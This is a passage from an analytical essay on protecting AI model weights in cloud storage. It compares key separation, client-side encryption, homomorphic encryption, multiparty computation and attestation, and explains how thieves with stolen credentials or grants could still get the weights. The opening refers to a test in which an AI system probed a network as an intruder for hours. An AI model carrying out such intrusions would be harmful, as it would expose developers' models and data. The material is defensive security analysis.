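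Defenders of the access view can fairly reply that the network, as Zorz notes, had no security team and no response to intrusions, by humans or by AI. In a real company, someone could have noticed a program probing hardened services for hours and cut it off. Fifteen hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed on a closely watched network.

But detection works only if someone acts on it. Capital One received alerts on the first day of the main theft but did not discover the theft until four months later. Defenders are getting some of the same tools as attackers. In July 2026, AISI described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. AISI has not published a version of the test with defenders present, so nobody knows how many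 of the 23 successful runs defenders would have stopped.

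## The view that a separate authority should control the key

Since even careful companies get some permissions wrong, a second view holds that one wrong permission should not be enough to expose the data. Its supporters want one team to decide who can access the files in storage and another to decide who can use the key that decrypts them. Security engineers call this separation of duties. A thief then needs an identity that both teams have approved.

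AWS customers can do this with a customer-managed key, because the key service checks the caller again after S3 has approved the request. Capital One's firewall had a role that could read credit card applications the firewall did not need. If the bank had let only its credit card software use the key, S3 would have refused Thompson's downloads, however broad the firewall's storage permissions were.

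### Amazon's example of two locks

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* is a tutorial that builds such an arrangement from scratch. It uses three roles:

- The bucket administrator creates the bucket and sets its policy, but should not be able to read the files in it.
- The key administrator creates the key and decides who can use it, but cannot encrypt or decrypt with it and has no access to the bucket.
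- The data user, a role attached to a rented server, can read and write the files and use the key, but cannot change the rules for either.

The bucket administrator also attaches a policy rejecting any upload that does not specify this key. Without that policy, a program could save a file under S3's default key, and anyone with permission to read the bucket could open it. The policy applies only to new uploads, so existing files keep their current encryption.

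The tutorial then tests whether the key controls access separately from the storage permissions. The data user uploads a document from the server and downloads it again. The key administrator then removes the data user from the key's list of users and changes nothing else. The storage permissions still allow the download, but it now fails with an "Access Denied" error from S3. Once the key administrator puts the data user back on the list, the same command works again.

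AWS's reason for using two teams is that a configuration mistake by one team alone does not expose the data. If the storage team gives the wrong people access to the bucket, those people still cannot read the files, because the key team has not given them permission to use the key.

The tutorial is less convincing about stolen credentials. It states that the data user's role is not for "any arbitrary application that happens to have the role's credentials", but its policies don't enforce this, because they contain no rule about the machine or network a request comes from. A thief who copies the role's credential off the server can use it from anywhere until it expires.

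### A missing slash and asterisk

A mistake in the tutorial is also a good argument for having a separate authority control the key. The bucket administrator's policy allows every S3 action on every bucket and file, then denies seven of those actions, including reading, writing and deleting files. In AWS a denial always overrides a permission, so these denials should keep the administrator from accessing the files' contents.

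But the denial applies only to the bucket, under this name:

arn:aws:s3:::secure-demo-bucket

According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3*, the reference list of what each permission covers, reading a file is an action on an object and not on a bucket. An object's name includes the file:

arn:aws:s3:::secure-demo-bucket/file-name

The denial needed a slash and an asterisk after the bucket's name to cover every file. The tutorial includes them in the data user's policy and in the bucket's own policy, but leaves them out here. A request to read a file therefore never matches the denial, and the broad permission above it applies. S3's own rules thus allow the bucket administrator to read everything in the bucket.

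The key still prevents this, because the bucket administrator's policy gives no permission to use the key and the key administrator has not added that role to the list of users. When the bucket administrator requests a file, S3 approves the request but the key service refuses to decrypt the file, so the download fails. An Amazon consultant made this mistake in the S3 permissions in a lesson on how to use both controls. Mistakes this small are hard to spot, and companies that copy a published policy also copy its mistakes.

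The key does not prevent everything that the missing characters allow. Deleting a file requires no key, so the bucket administrator could destroy the weights. The administrator could also read any older file that S3 had encrypted with its default key, and could change the bucket's default encryption so that new files no longer used the protected key. That change would not affect the programs in the tutorial, which have to name the key in every upload, but a training job that relied on the bucket's default would start saving weights that the administrator could read.

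### Other ways to get use of the key

AWS states that no identity can use a key unless a policy or grant allows it. This includes the key's creator and the account's root user, the built-in login that nobody can delete. Ordinary role permissions have no effect on a key unless the customer enables them in the key's policy.

AWS's *Default key policy* describes a statement that gives the account full access to the key and lets the account's administrators grant that access through role permissions. If a customer creates a key programmatically without supplying a policy, this statement is the whole policy. If the customer uses AWS's web console, the policy begins with the same statement, then lists the administrators and users the customer picked.

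The tutorial creates its key in the console and never removes the default statement. Anyone who can edit role permissions can therefore give a role the right to decrypt, and the key service will accept it, so the account's administrators control access to both the data and the key. The tutorial is wrong to claim that naming the data user in the key policy prevents these administrators from accidentally giving other roles the right to decrypt.

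Wildcards, the asterisks that stand for "everything" in a policy, make accidents more likely. If a company lets its backup program decrypt with every key in the account, then under the default policy that program can also use the key for the model weights, without the key team's approval. AWS's *Least-privilege permissions* warns that an identity with all key actions in both the key policy and its own permissions can both manage the key and decrypt with it. Key administrators' permissions also contain wildcards, so if AWS adds an operation whose name begins with a verb they already hold, such as "Create" or "Put", they get it automatically.

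AWS has a good reason for the default. If a policy names one user and the company later deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the company has to ask AWS Support to restore access. A developer could lose the use of its own model in the meantime. AWS re:Post's *How can I prevent IAM policies from allowing a user or role* suggests a compromise in which the company keeps the default statement but adds a condition that limits it to the root user. Ordinary role permissions then no longer give access to the key, and the company can still use the root user to recover from a mistake. It has to guard the root login very carefully, since anyone who has it can rewrite the key policy.

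Key administrators are a further weakness. They normally have no permission to decrypt, but AWS warns that they can give it to themselves or to others, because they can change the key policy. The tutorial explicitly denies encryption and decryption to the key administrator's role, so the role gains nothing by adding itself to the list of users, but it can still add another role.

They can also create grants. A grant is a permission to use one key that sits outside the key policy, and AWS services often rely on grants for temporary access. AWS compares the right to create grants to the right to rewrite the policy. Someone who can create grants can let others use the key, including identities in another company's account, without having permission to use it themselves. A key can have up to 50,000 grants, so an extra one is easy to overlook. Grants also stay in force when the key team edits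 the policy, so a team that has just removed a thief from the list of users should check the grants too.

The console's default policy restricts ordinary key users more tightly, allowing them to create grants only for AWS services that act on their behalf. If a company's own policy leaves out this condition, a thief with the data user's role could create a grant for an identity he controls. He could then use the grant after the company has cut off the stolen role, though he would still need a way to read the bucket.

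### Why the second lock is missing in Azure and Google Cloud

In Azure and Google Cloud storage, a person or program needs only read permission to read a file encrypted with a customer-managed key. The storage service uses the key under its own identity, so the key does not add a second check on the reader.

Google Cloud calls this identity a service agent. The customer gives the agent permission to use the key. Readers then request files in the usual way, without needing permission to use the key themselves, and the agent decrypts the files as long as it still has its permission and the key is active.

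Azure works similarly, according to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*. The key's administrator lets a managed identity associated with the storage account use the key. Azure Storage uses that identity to unlock the account's encryption key whenever anyone reads or writes data. Cribl, whose software stores customers' log data, says in its help pages that its service reads and writes files protected by a customer's key in Azure but "never accesses your key and needs no Key Vault permission".

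*Understanding Customer Managed Encryption Keys (CMKs) in AWS, Azure and GCP*, by the security company Tenable, explains that engineers who learned on AWS may assume a customer-managed key protects a sensitive bucket from a role with access to all of a project's storage. On Azure and GCP it doesn't, and a permission granted by mistake is enough to read the data.

Tenable does not call either design better. Azure and Google use the simpler design, which gives a company fewer permissions to get wrong. The complexity of AWS's design could also let an attacker take over a key and hold the data to ransom. Tenable's neutrality seems fair for ordinary company data. But only a few roles need model weights, so the extra permission takes little work to manage, and AWS's second check seems well worth having.

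Putting the key under another organization's control does not restore a separate check on who reads the data. Microsoft's *Configure cross-tenant customer-managed keys for a new storage account* describes a software company that stores a client's data in Azure while the client keeps the key in its own tenant, a separate directory of identities and resources. The software company cannot access the key itself, but its storage still needs access to the key to encrypt and decrypt the data, so anyone with permission to read the files receives them decrypted.

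Customers on these clouds can still use a customer-managed key to shut off access to their data. If the customer disables the key, Google's service agent stops decrypting, and Microsoft states that reads and writes fail for all users. This cuts off everyone at once, whereas on AWS the key team can remove one role's access to the key and leave the others working. An Azure storage administrator can also switch a storage account back to Microsoft's own keys at any time. If that happens before the key team disables the customer's key, disabling it will no longer block access.

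### What a thief can read with each stolen identity

The following table applies AWS's rules to four stolen identities. The storage reader can read the bucket, but nobody has deliberately given it permission to use the key. The training job needs both permissions because it loads saved weights to continue training. A server that runs the finished model also needs both. The key administrator can change the key's rules but cannot read the bucket. The account administrator can change the permissions of any role in the account that holds the weights.

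In the two right-hand columns, only the training job's role can decrypt with the key, and the company has limited the account-wide statement to the root user.

| Stolen identity | Provider's key | Customer-managed key with the default policy | Customer-managed key restricted to one role | Restricted key in a separate account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage reader | Reads the weights | Blocked, unless a broad permission also covers the key | Blocked | Blocked |
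| Training job | Reads the weights | Reads the weights | Reads the weights | Reads the weights |
| Key administrator | No such role | Cannot read alone, but can let others use the key | Cannot read alone, but can let others use the key | Cannot read alone, but can let others use the key |
| Account administrator | Reads the weights | Reads the weights after granting itself permission | Reads the weights by taking on the training job's role | Reads the weights by taking on the training job's role |

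The training job must read the weights to run, so its role needs that access in every arrangement. Both teams were right to approve the role, and a thief who steals its credential gets the access they approved. Separation of duties helps a company give permissions to the right identities, but it can't protect the company from a thief who steals the credential of one of those identities.

Restricting the key works well against roles that can read storage but can't use the key. Most of the roles that a careless policy exposes are of this kind, such as a firewall, a backup program or an analyst's login. A developer may have hundreds of them and only a few that load weights. If the developer relies on least privilege alone, a mistake in any role's storage permissions can expose the weights. With a restricted key, only the short list of roles allowed to use the key has to be correct.

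A thief with a key administrator's credentials can't read the weights unless he also has credentials for an account that can read the storage. With both, he can add that account to the key's list of users and download the weights. Ideally, the two accounts belong to different teams with separate logins and computers. The key administrator's credentials alone are enough for sabotage, because the default policy lets key administrators disable the key or schedule its deletion.

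A thief with administrator rights in the account that holds the data can still read the weights when the key is in a separate account, as the account administrator's row shows. AWS correctly points out that even the data account's root user cannot change the key's policy, but the thief doesn't need to change it. The training job's role is still in the data account, so he can add himself to its trust policy, the list of who may take on the role, and read the weights as the training job. To prevent this, a company has to put the role out of reach of the account's administrators too, for example with a rule set above the level of the account.

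These results hold for AWS. In Azure and Google Cloud, the storage reader would get the weights under any of the customer-managed keys.

### Noticing a theft and cutting it off

A separately controlled key does not stop a thief who has the training job's role, but it gives the company another record of what he does and another way to stop him partway through the theft.

The key service logs each request to decrypt a data key, and on AWS each entry includes the file's name. The key team can study this log without access to the weights. But a theft looks much like the normal start of a training job or model server. A company could compare the log with its own record of starts, because each start should produce one full set of decryptions. If twenty servers started overnight and the log shows twenty-one sets, the company should investigate the extra set. The comparison fails if the company lets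 S3 reuse a bucket-level key, because the log then no longer has an entry for every file.

In Azure and Google Cloud, the storage service makes requests to the key under its own identity. A log of those requests would therefore be little help in identifying who read a file, and the company would have to rely on the storage service's access log for that.

On AWS, the key team can cut off a thief by removing the stolen role's permission to use the key, as the tutorial does in its test. Legitimate machines that use the role also lose access, but a model server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep working until it restarts. It is therefore reasonable for a company to cut off access before investigating.

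The company still has to act quickly. A thief may need less than half an hour to copy a large model, and nothing done to the key afterwards affects the files he has already copied. A withdrawn grant usually stops working within seconds but sometimes takes several minutes. Capital One took four months to find its theft, so being able to cut off access to the key would not have helped.

Keeping the key in a separate account helps most when the key team removes a stolen role's access. If the key is in the same account as the data and has the default policy, an intruder with administrator rights can restore that access immediately. A separate account prevents this and also stops the intruder from deleting the key.

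### Limits on which service and which file

A key policy can attach conditions to a permission. One common condition lets a role use the key only through a named service, such as S3 in a particular region. This stops a thief from sending encrypted data keys directly to the key service, but a thief with the training job's role does not need to, because an ordinary download from S3 satisfies the condition.

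A company can also require that a request began at a particular AWS service, because AWS lets customers check the first service in a chain of requests as well as the last. This limits what a thief can do with the role, unless the role can also start requests at that service. Neither condition makes the log more informative, except that requests by other routes now fail and are recorded as errors. Cutting off the role works the same way as before.

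Conditions can also depend on the file. When S3 encrypts a data key, it attaches a label called an encryption context, which contains the file's full name. The key service decrypts the data key only if the request includes the same label. AWS describes conditions on this label as the most effective way to limit what a permission covers.

A developer with several models under one key could use such conditions to let each role decrypt only its own model. A thief who stole one role's credentials could still decrypt that role's model, but not the others. If the thief tried, the refused requests would appear in the log and should stand out more than successful ones. The developer could then cut off access to one model while keeping the rest available. A separate key for each model would do the same and is probably easier to check.

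File conditions are also easy to get wrong. If S3 reuses a bucket-level key, the label contains the bucket's name instead of the file's, and AWS re:Post warns that existing policies based on file names will not work. AWS admits that earlier versions of its documentation showed conditions that could allow requests with no label. AWS now rejects policies written that way.

Rules about network addresses were the best access measure against a copied credential, but they are hard to apply to the key because they can also block S3's own call to the key service. AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve Access Denied errors* recommends an exception for requests that an AWS service makes on someone's behalf. A company should put its network rule on the bucket and use the key's conditions for other purposes.

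### Approval by several people

A company can require two people to agree before anyone changes who may use a key. AWS suggests a simple version for an administrator's login, where one person holds the password and another holds the device that generates the second proof of identity. A thief who steals only the password cannot log in, and neither employee can misuse the login alone. More elaborate systems hold a proposed change until a second person confirms it.

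Requiring a second person's approval is a good remedy for the case in the key administrator's row of the table. Changes to a key policy are rare, so the delay causes little disruption. But the approval has to cover every way of giving out access, including grants, the default policy's account-wide statement and the trust policy of any role that may use the key. If one of them is left out, a thief can use it to get access without the second person's approval.

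Requiring approval for changes doesn't stop a thief who already has the training job's role, because he doesn't need to change anything. A company could also require a person to approve each use of the key. With a thousand model servers that each restart once a week, that would mean more than 140 approvals a day, many at night and most routine. People who approve that many requests stop reading them. Approval is more practical for employees' requests to copy the weights, which should be rare.

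Requiring approval also helps with detection, because an intruder who tries to give himself access to a key has to ask a person who may question the request. But requiring approval to remove access can do harm, because staff might have to wait for a colleague to wake up during a theft. A sensible rule therefore requires two people to grant access but only one to revoke it.

### Keys outside the cloud

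Some companies do not want the cloud provider to hold the master key. AWS lets a customer connect its key service to a key manager outside AWS. Google Cloud's *Use customer-managed encryption keys* also lists external storage as an option for keys, alongside storage in software or in hardware modules. When the master key is held externally, the provider has to send a request to the customer's system each time it needs the key.

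This helps a company that worries about its provider, because neither the provider's staff, nor a court that orders the provider to hand over data, nor an intruder in the provider's key service can decrypt stored files without the customer's cooperation. The provider's storage service still handles the readable file during each download, as with any server-side encryption.

A thief with the training job's role can still get the weights. S3 accepts his request and passes the encrypted data key to the key service, which calls the external manager. The manager receives a request from AWS on behalf of a role that may use the key, so it responds as it would for a real training job. To respond differently, it would need more information, such as proof of which machine and software sent the request.

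An external key manager helps with detection because its log is outside the cloud account, where an intruder who controls the account cannot erase it. It also gives the customer the most reliable way to shut off the key, since the customer can disconnect the manager without using the cloud, even if the intruder has locked them out of their account.

The same property makes the arrangement fragile. AWS leaves the customer responsible for the availability and durability of an external key. If the key manager goes down, no new model server can load its weights, and if the customer loses the key, it loses every file that depends on it. A large AI developer can afford to run several copies of the key manager in different places, but each copy is another target it has to protect.

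### Stated reasons for each use of a key

Google also offers Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason to requests for a customer's key. The customer can refuse requests made for certain reasons, such as the provider's support staff wanting to see data. Like external keys, the feature is meant to stop a provider from decrypting data for its own purposes.

The provider supplies the reasons. It knows whether a request began with its own staff or with one of the customer's identities, but not whether a thief is using that identity. If someone uses the training job's stolen role to download the weights, the provider will describe the request as the customer reading its own data. A rule that blocked requests with this reason would also block the real training job.

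A customer can use the recorded reasons to spot unexpected access by the provider, and can cut off that access without affecting its own machines. The reasons are little help in detecting a stolen role, because the thief's requests and the training job's requests have the same recorded reason.

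## The view that data should be encrypted before it reaches the cloud

In every arrangement described so far, including the external key manager, the storage service decrypts the file before sending it out. Supporters of client-side encryption want the customer to encrypt each file on its own machine and upload the ciphertext. The service then has no key and can return only ciphertext. A thief whose stolen role can only read the bucket therefore gets encrypted files, even if the company has set its storage permissions carelessly.

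*The Fallacy of Storage Encryption (TDE, FDE, and SSE)*, a white paper from Ubiq, which sells encryption software, recommends protecting the data itself instead of the storage. Ubiq's product is meant to reveal data only "to the right identities under the right conditions". This solves only part of the problem, because a thief with a stolen credential looks like one of the right identities.

### A weights file from upload to theft

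AWS provides a software library, the Amazon S3 Encryption Client, that does the encrypting on the customer's machine. Suppose a training job uses it to save a finished model. AWS's *Understanding Amazon S3 client-side encryption options* sets out the steps:

1. The library encrypts the file with a new data key.
2. It encrypts the data key with a master key that the customer has chosen, and discards the readable copy of the data key.
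3. It uploads the encrypted file and the encrypted data key together.
4. When a model server later downloads the file, the library on that server uses the master key to recover the data key, then decrypts the file there.

This is envelope encryption again, but S3 is no longer involved. According to AWS's *Protecting data by using client-side encryption*, S3 does not detect that the upload is encrypted. It adds its own server-side encryption on top, as it does for any new file.

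If a thief steals a role that can read the bucket but cannot use the master key, S3 still accepts his request. It removes its own layer of encryption and sends him the file, which is still encrypted with the customer's data key. He also gets the encrypted data key, but he can't decrypt it without the master key. Guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible, so he can't use the two terabytes he copied.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a format of this kind designed specifically for weights. It encrypts each tensor, or block of weights, under its own data key, but leaves the file's header readable so that existing software can find the blocks. A thief can read the names and dimensions of the model's layers from the header. He can also load the file with ordinary software, but the weights will still be encrypted and therefore meaningless.

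Encryption adds modest overhead. For Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, it added 178 kilobytes to the file. Loading all the weights through NumPy, a numerical library, took 95 seconds with encryption and 41 without. Most of the extra time went into copying data in memory. Decrypting one block of about 300 megabytes took 0.055 seconds. At that speed, a machine could decrypt a two-terabyte model in about six minutes.

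Zhu and colleagues assume that the thief has the whole file and none of the keys, and they do not study how to protect the key service. That is reasonable for designing a file format, but a thief who has stolen a model server's role credentials may be able to use the key service to decrypt the file.

### Where the master key is

Client-side encryption depends on keeping the master key safe. AWS customers can store that key in the AWS key service, in a hardware security module or in their own key software. The table shows what a thief gets by stealing the credential of a server that downloads the weights.

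| Where the master key is | Thief uses the copied credential on his own computer | Thief runs his own code on the server |
|---|---|---|
| In the key service, and the server's role may use it | Readable weights | Readable weights |
| In a file on the server | Ciphertext | Readable weights |
| With another identity, and the server has no access to it | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |

On AWS, encrypting data before upload adds little protection against a thief with stolen credentials if the key is kept in the key service. The thief can download the ciphertext, ask the key service to decrypt the data key and then decrypt the file himself. He needs the same two permissions to steal a file protected by server-side encryption with a customer-managed key.

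Encrypting data before upload adds more protection on Azure and Google Cloud, where the storage service uses a customer-managed key to decrypt files for anyone with permission to read them. If the customer encrypts a file before upload, the reader also needs access to the key.

Client-side encryption also makes it easier to restrict the key by network address. The company's server calls the key service directly, so the key team can refuse calls from outside the company's network, and a thief who has copied the credential to his own computer gets no data key. Under server-side encryption, such a rule can block S3's own call to the key service. However, with client-side encryption, the key's log shows which file each request concerned only if the company adds useful labels to its requests. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encryption Client concepts* recommends such labels but leaves them optional.

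Keeping the key in a file on the server defeats a thief like Thompson, who copied a credential and used it from elsewhere. But a developer with thousands of model servers would have thousands of copies of the key, plus any that end up in backups and disk images. The key service's log would not record their use, and the key team could not revoke them by editing a policy. If each server fetches the key at startup from a cloud service that its role can read, a thief with that role's credentials can fetch it too.

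The thief fails both times only in the table's last row, but a server without access to the key can't run the model. This arrangement therefore suits weights that nobody is running, such as backups, retired models and the intermediate copies saved during training. In *AWS Ends SSE-C Encryption, and a Ransomware Vector*, Mogull (2026) describes protecting his personal backups this way for years, with a key that never left his own system.

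A public and private key pair makes encryption before upload practical for large companies. The training job encrypts each data key with the public key, which can't decrypt anything, and the company keeps the private key offline. This avoids a problem with server-side encryption under a customer-managed key, which requires even a job that only saves large files to have permission to decrypt. An intruder on the training machine could still copy the weights from its memory, but couldn't use the machine's credentials to decrypt copies saved earlier.

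AWS advises most customers to stay with server-side encryption because it is simpler. A customer that keeps its own master key risks losing it, as it would with an external key manager. Some AWS services also can't read files that the customer encrypted before uploading them, but this hardly matters for model weights, which only the developer's own software needs to read.

### Keys sent with each request

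S3 can also encrypt files with a key that the customer holds. The customer generates a 256-bit key and sends it to S3 with each upload. S3 encrypts the file and then wipes the key from its memory. To download the file, the customer must send the same key again, and S3 checks that it matches before decrypting.

An attacker needs more than a stolen role to read such a file, but S3's machines briefly handle both the key and the readable file. Client-side encryption avoids this.

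The option was never popular. Mogull, chief analyst at the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, writes that he never met a customer using it. AWS introduced it when customers had no other way to control the keys S3 used, and the key service soon made it unnecessary for most of them.

Criminals later used S3's own encryption to hold files for ransom. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025), from Halcyon, a company that sells ransomware protection, describes a group called Codefinger that had obtained AWS credentials with permission to read and write files. The group made S3 re-encrypt the victims' files under a key that only the group held, scheduled the files for deletion within seven days, and left a ransom note. Halcyon knew of two victims. They could not use AWS's logs to recover the files, because the logs held only a code computed from the key, and the key cannot be derived from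 that code.

AWS confirmed the campaign in *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects*. Its staff had noticed large numbers of copy operations that overwrote files with newly encrypted versions. The criminals used valid credentials and did not exploit any flaw in AWS. AWS admitted that it had difficulty telling their requests from legitimate ones, although its automatic defenses stopped a high percentage of the attempts.

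S3's encryption worked as designed. S3 decrypted the files when the criminals read them and encrypted them again when the criminals wrote them back, because they had permission to do both. Mogull notes that they needed no permission from the key service. A restricted customer-managed key would have kept S3 from decrypting the originals for them, but they could still have overwritten the files with other data.

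Only a surviving copy helps against this. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) advised that victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning, which makes S3 keep earlier versions of each file. Mogull thinks the criminals probably deleted the earlier versions too. AWS also recommends keeping backups in a different bucket, perhaps in another account. That seems safer for an AI developer whose bucket holds the results of months of training.

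On November 19, 2025, AWS announced that it would disable customer-supplied keys by default. It began the change on April 6, 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), and finished in 37 regions that month. New buckets now reject uploads that use these keys, except in the Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions. AWS also changed existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted with such keys, but did not change buckets in accounts that had such files.

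AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* explains how customers can turn SSE-C back on for a bucket, although Mogull's title says that AWS has ended the feature. A thief can also turn it on if the role he stole has permission to change the bucket's encryption settings. Programs that only read and write files don't need that permission, so a company that practices least privilege would rarely grant it.

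### Why tokens cannot replace weights

A model cannot calculate with tokens like those that protected Social Security numbers at Capital One. Capital One, which now sells its tokenization software, says a token keeps the format of the original value and that the same value always produces the same token. These properties are enough for a bank to match its records.

Replacing a model's weights with tokens would break its arithmetic, because a token does not keep the size of the number it replaces. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 4 to give 2. If the token for 0.5 is 0.83, the result is 3.32 instead, and the next layer uses that wrong result. The server would have to convert the tokens back to the original weights before calculating.

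A bank seldom needs to convert tokens back to the original values. A server running a model needs the real value of every weight it uses to produce a word, so it would have to convert them all and would end up holding the readable weights. Capital One recommends tokens for training AI models, but as replacements for sensitive values in the training data.

Encrypting only some of the weights would be closer to what the bank did. The format by Zhu and colleagues allows this, and in a test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random 10 percent of the blocks added only about 5 percent to the time needed to save the model. But they tested only speed and memory use, not whether a thief with the other 90 percent could rebuild the missing blocks by training the model a little further. Full encryption adds so little overhead that a developer has no good reason to take this risk.

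### Calculating with encrypted weights

Client-side encryption does not protect weights on the model server, because the server has to decrypt them before using them. Homomorphic encryption would remove that step by letting the server compute on encrypted data and get the correct answer in encrypted form.

In a toy version, the secret key is 101. Encrypting a number means adding a random multiple of 101 to it, and decrypting means dividing the result by 101 and keeping the remainder.

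weight: 3 + 7 × 101 = 710

input: 4 + 5 × 101 = 509

product: 710 × 509 = 361,390

The server multiplies 710 by 509 without knowing the key or either original number. Whoever has the key divides the product, 361,390, by 101 and gets a remainder of 12, which is 3 × 4. Addition works too, since 710 + 509 = 1,219, which leaves a remainder of 7, or 3 + 4.

An attacker could easily break this toy scheme. Real schemes hide each number better by adding small random errors, but the server can multiply their ciphertexts only a limited number of times before it has to refresh them in a slow step called bootstrapping.

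If a developer encrypted its weights in this way, a thief could take over a model server and still not find a readable copy. But the model's answers would also be encrypted, and in an ordinary scheme the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights. The developer would have to keep that key on a separate machine that decrypts only answers, because a thief who could get that machine to decrypt the weights would have the model.

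Most research on homomorphic encryption for language models aims instead to hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights unencrypted on the server and states that it does not protect them. *FHEON* (2025) uses the same setup and mentions encrypted weights as a possible extension. Exceptions include *FAME* (2025), which encrypts both sides of a matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) treats encrypted weights as one of two common settings and says the choice affects only speed.

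Speed is already the main difficulty. Fan and colleagues took 366.4 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, about a hundred words, with Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model. They used one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. On eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation chips, the time was 21.6 seconds, close to the 20 seconds another group had reported for the same hardware.

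These times cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the model has to make another pass for each token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports 544 seconds per token on an H100 for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights. For Llama-3-8B, the paper's formula predicts 26 minutes per token for bootstrapping alone. These times are hard to compare with the others because the system also does the extra work of choosing each token under encryption, so that the user can stay offline.

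Encrypting the weights would make this slower. Fan's group and You's group multiply encrypted inputs by unencrypted weights. If the weights were encrypted too, the server would have to multiply two ciphertexts, which takes an extra, slow step each time.

Larger models would be even slower. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 53 minutes on eight H100s to process a hundred words, and its weights would still be readable. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) puts homomorphic encryption at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing for full language models. This is a general estimate, not a measurement, but the results above give no reason to think it is much too pessimistic.

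### Splitting the weights among several parties

Secure multiparty computation splits each weight into shares instead of encrypting it. Several servers each hold a share of every weight, and they run the model jointly without ever recombining the shares.

Suppose two servers work only with the last two digits of any number, and the weight is 7. Server A gets a random share, 61. Server B gets 46, because 61 + 46 = 107, which ends in 07. Either share alone could belong to any weight. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each server multiplies its own share:

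server A: 61 × 3 = 183, keep 83

server B: 46 × 3 = 138, keep 38

sum: 83 + 38 = 121, keep 21

The result is 7 × 3, and neither server has had access to the 7. But after the first layer of a model, the inputs are split into shares too, because they depend on the weights. To multiply two shared numbers, the servers mask them with random values and exchange the masked results, as *SecureRouter* (2026) describes. Running a language model takes so many of these multiplications that traffic between the servers becomes a large part of the overhead.

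A thief who takes complete control of one server gets only random numbers, and has to break into the other server as well to get the weights. The protection therefore depends on keeping the servers under separate control. If the same administrators run both from one cloud account, a single stolen administrator's login may be enough. Splitting only the stored file would take far less computing, but the model server would then have to join the shares, and a thief there could read the weights.

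The best recent times are much shorter than those for homomorphic encryption. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used two RTX PRO 6000 chips, one for each party. With an input of 128 tokens, GPT-2 took 1.07 seconds and GPT-Neo, which has about 1.3 billion weights, took 5.1 seconds. BERT-base, a small model, took 1.15 seconds, compared with 15 seconds on one H100 in the test by You and colleagues.

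These times do not reflect all the resources required. For each run of GPT-Neo, the two parties exchanged 3.9 gigabytes of data and used up 66 gigabytes of keys that someone had to generate in advance. Ma and colleagues estimate that distance would also slow the computation, with BERT-base taking 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a long-distance one. A developer that puts the servers in different companies' data centers, to make it harder to steal from all of them, would probably face long-distance delays.

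Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, although their method can also be used with weights split into shares. They assume that both servers follow the protocol and that at most one tries to learn the secrets. Their security proof therefore does not cover an intruder who changes the software on a server, because that server would no longer be following the protocol.

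Larger models take far longer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure AI services, PUMA was the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights by this method, taking about five minutes per token. Most tests use models no larger than BERT, which is thousands of times smaller than a trillion-weight model.

A developer could accept such delays for a rare and very sensitive calculation, but not for a service with millions of users. Decrypting the weights inside shielded hardware slows a model far less. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput when they ran language models on H100s with this shielding turned on.

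## The view that keys should go only to verified machines

Some processors and graphics chips can hide a running program's memory from everyone else who uses or manages the machine, and can support a signed report of the software the machine has loaded. On this view, the key service should require this report before it releases a data key. The service can then check what software is requesting the key as well as whose credential is being used. A thief who has copied a credential to his own computer cannot produce the report.

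Engineers call the shielded area a trusted execution environment, the signed report an attestation, and running software this way confidential computing. A trusted execution environment can be part of a processor or a whole virtual machine, the share of a physical computer that a cloud customer rents.

*Confidential Computing for AI* argues for this view and comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Like most writing on the subject, it warns about administrators and cloud staff, since an administrator with full control of a machine can read data in memory while a program is using it. Against a stolen credential, the more useful protection is the check on the machine before the key is released.

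### How a server proves what it is running

AWS offers attestation for enclaves (isolated compartments inside a rented server) and, since September 2025, for whole servers. Before that, according to AWS (2025), customers could lock their own administrators out of a server but could not verify that a particular server was locked.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the process for a whole server. For model weights, it would work like this:

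1. The developer builds a disk image containing the operating system, the drivers and the program that loads the model. The build also produces reference measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. A server starts from the image, and a virtual security chip called NitroTPM measures the programs that run at start-up. These programs contain hashes of the software that loads after them and refuse anything that doesn't match. One measurement can therefore cover all the code on the server.
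3. Software on the server creates a public and private key pair. The private key stays in the server's memory.
4. Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among customers, signs a document containing the measurements and the public key.
5. The server sends this document to the key service with the encrypted data key. It signs the request with its role's credential as usual.
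6. The key service checks the role and the signature on the document, then compares the measurements with the approved values in the key policy.
7. If everything matches, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key and sends it back.

The key service normally returns a readable data key. If the request is attested, according to AWS's *Decrypt*, the service leaves the field for the readable key empty and returns, in a second field, an encrypted copy of the key that only the private key can open.

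Two of these steps require some trust in Amazon. Its hypervisor signs the document, so the customer relies on Amazon to report honestly. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* adds that Amazon controls the earliest start-up code and always reports the same values for it, so that Amazon can update the code safely. Customers therefore can't use those values to check the code.

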